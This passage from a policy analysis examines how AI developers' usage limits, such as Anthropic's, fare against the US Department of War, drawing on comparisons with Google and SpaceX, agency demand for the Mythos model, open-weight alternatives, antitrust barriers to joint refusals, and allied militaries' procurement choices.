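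The Department did not try to exclude Google from its supply chain. Google was easier to replace in 2018 than Anthropic was in early 2026, and it was leaving rather than asking to stay on its own terms. The officials in charge were also different, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most.

SpaceX was much harder to replace. In June 2025, Trump and the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, quarrelled in public over a spending bill. Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin retiring Dragon, the only American spacecraft then regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. He took back the threat within hours, and the main contracts continued.

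A supplier's leverage depends more on what its rivals can deliver soon than on how many rivals there are. In April 2025 the Space Force divided 54 planned national security satellite launches among three companies, with 28 going to SpaceX, 19 to United Launch Alliance and 7 to Blue Origin. Neither of the other two could have quickly taken over SpaceX's share, because United Launch Alliance's new rocket had only just been certified for such missions and Blue Origin's had flown once.

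The quarrel shows that a government has trouble dropping a supplier it needs, but it did not involve a usage limit. An earlier episode is more like the Anthropic dispute. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's ability to control drones with its Starlink satellite service, because it had never intended Starlink as a weapon. A few months later, the Pentagon was buying Starlink service for Ukraine. SpaceX could enforce its restriction because it operated the satellites, and Ukraine had no comparable network to switch to.

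### Agencies that wanted Mythos anyway

Anthropic's Mythos model was a test of whether a large enough lead could overcome the government's ban. In April 2026 the company released Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, saying the model was too good at hacking for a wider release. Government agencies soon asked for access. An administration official told Axios that "every agency except War" wanted to use Anthropic (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). The official gave the example of the Department of Energy, which worries about Chinese attacks on the electricity grid and has little reason to care about Anthropic's limits.

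The National Security Agency (NSA) already had the model, and a source told Axios that it was being used more widely within the Department (*Scoop*, 2026). The Inquirer reported that by August officials were calling the NSA's use "experimental". The agency was testing the military's own defences and looking for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A former senior official said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

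Parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Other agencies wanted Mythos but had no clear guidance on whether they could use it (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*). In August, a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to the headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

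The administration was divided over Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that the company and Trump were "in tune", but Michael said afterwards, in September, that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). The Inquirer reports that when Michael was asked in May whether Anthropic could do anything to regain favour, he answered "not at the Department of War".

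The Air Force also wavered. Within a month of its July notice to contractors, it told them that they did not have to remove Anthropic's products for now, but that the outcome of the litigation could reverse this. A Pentagon official called the change temporary. The Air Force may therefore have been waiting for the courts rather than backing down because it needed Anthropic.

Mythos weakened the ban, but nobody has shown that it won acceptance for either usage limit. Using Mythos to find flaws in a power company's software breaks neither limit, so the Energy Department would give up nothing by agreeing to them. The NSA would be a better test because surveillance is its main job. The terms on which it used Mythos are not public, so it is unclear whether they included the limit on mass domestic surveillance.

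### Models that nobody can withdraw

If every leading developer insists on the same limit, the Department can turn to an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download and run it. Once the Department has a copy, the developer cannot switch it off or take it back. Engineers can also retrain it to stop refusing certain tasks.

Sankar said the Department already uses Nvidia's Nemotron. *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos A 'National Security Moment'* (Jain, 2026) reports that Michael described open-source models as an important new direction for the Pentagon. In the earlier example, suppose an open-weight model is worth 75 to the agency. Even if the developers of A and B both insist on a limit, the agency will switch to the open-weight model once the limit makes it lose more than 25 in value. An open-weight model that is ready to use therefore reduces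 the developers' leverage even if the agency never uses it.

Open-weight models are usually less capable than closed ones. Many of the strong ones are Chinese, and the Department is unlikely to trust those with targeting or intelligence. According to the Inquirer, American experts think China's most advanced models are perhaps six months or less behind those of the United States. American open-weight models may be further behind.

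A six-month lag may be tolerable for much of the Department's work, such as searching reports. The Department kept using Claude for about seven months after falling out with Anthropic, and by the end its installed copies were probably at least that far behind the newest models. But in cyber operations, being six months behind an adversary could matter a lot, which helps explain why the NSA wanted Mythos.

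An open-weight model's licence can also limit how it is used. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use until November 2024, when the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. Meta could not have monitored use on a classified server any better than Anthropic could. If a developer stops publishing new models, the Department would also need to find another source or let its copy become outdated.

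### Could developers hold a limit together?

One company's refusal achieves little if a good rival will do the work, so developers might want to refuse together. Suppose two equally good developers share a contract worth 20, and each would pay 8 to prevent a particular use, whoever supplies the model. If both forbid that use, the agency accepts the restriction and each earns 10. If only one forbids it, the other takes the whole contract and nets 20 − 8 = 12, while the one that forbade it nets −8. If neither forbids it, each nets 10 − 8 = 2.

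Each developer is better off dropping the limit, whatever its rival does. So both drop it and get 2, although they could have had 10 by both keeping it. Something like this may have happened in February 2026. Executives at OpenAI and Google reportedly shared some of Anthropic's concerns, but xAI had already accepted all lawful uses, and OpenAI soon made its own deal.

An agreement among the developers would solve the problem, but antitrust law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint refusal to supply a customer can be an illegal boycott. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers who had together stopped taking court-appointed cases until the District of Columbia raised their fees. The lawyers argued that better pay would improve the defence of poor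 people and that their boycott was a political protest, but the Court held that neither argument exempted them from antitrust law.

AI developers would be taking a large legal risk even if they were not asking for more money. A court might treat a narrow safety standard more leniently than a demand for higher fees, but in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids endangered the public. The Justice Department, which enforces antitrust law, also belongs to the same government as the customer the developers would be refusing.

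Developers have some lawful ways to reach a similar result. Each can independently adopt a limit that a rival has published. Because they negotiate new contracts often, each may keep the limit for fear that dropping it would lead the others to do the same. They can also lobby Congress together for a law that binds them all. The Defense Production Act gives companies antitrust protection for certain voluntary agreements, but the executive branch has to sponsor them, so they are little help to companies that want to restrict the executive branch.

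The Department's complaint about a private veto would be much stronger if developers set a limit jointly. When Anthropic refused alone, officials could buy from another developer. If every capable developer refused together, elected officials would have to use a worse model or accept a rule that voters had no say in.

### What allied militaries have done

Allied militaries have to worry about the American government as well as American developers, since Washington could order a company to stop supplying them. Their responses have differed. NATO bought a version of Maven from Palantir in 2025, which gave it a capable system quickly but made it more dependent on an American integrator. France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with the Paris developer Mistral to run its models on infrastructure under French control. The German military's IT company chose a version of Google's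 cloud that runs in its own data centres, cut off from the internet.

The German arrangement should keep working if the connection to Google fails, but Germany still needs Google for updates. France has less to fear from the US government, though it may have to accept a weaker model and would depend heavily on Mistral if Mistral were its only supplier.
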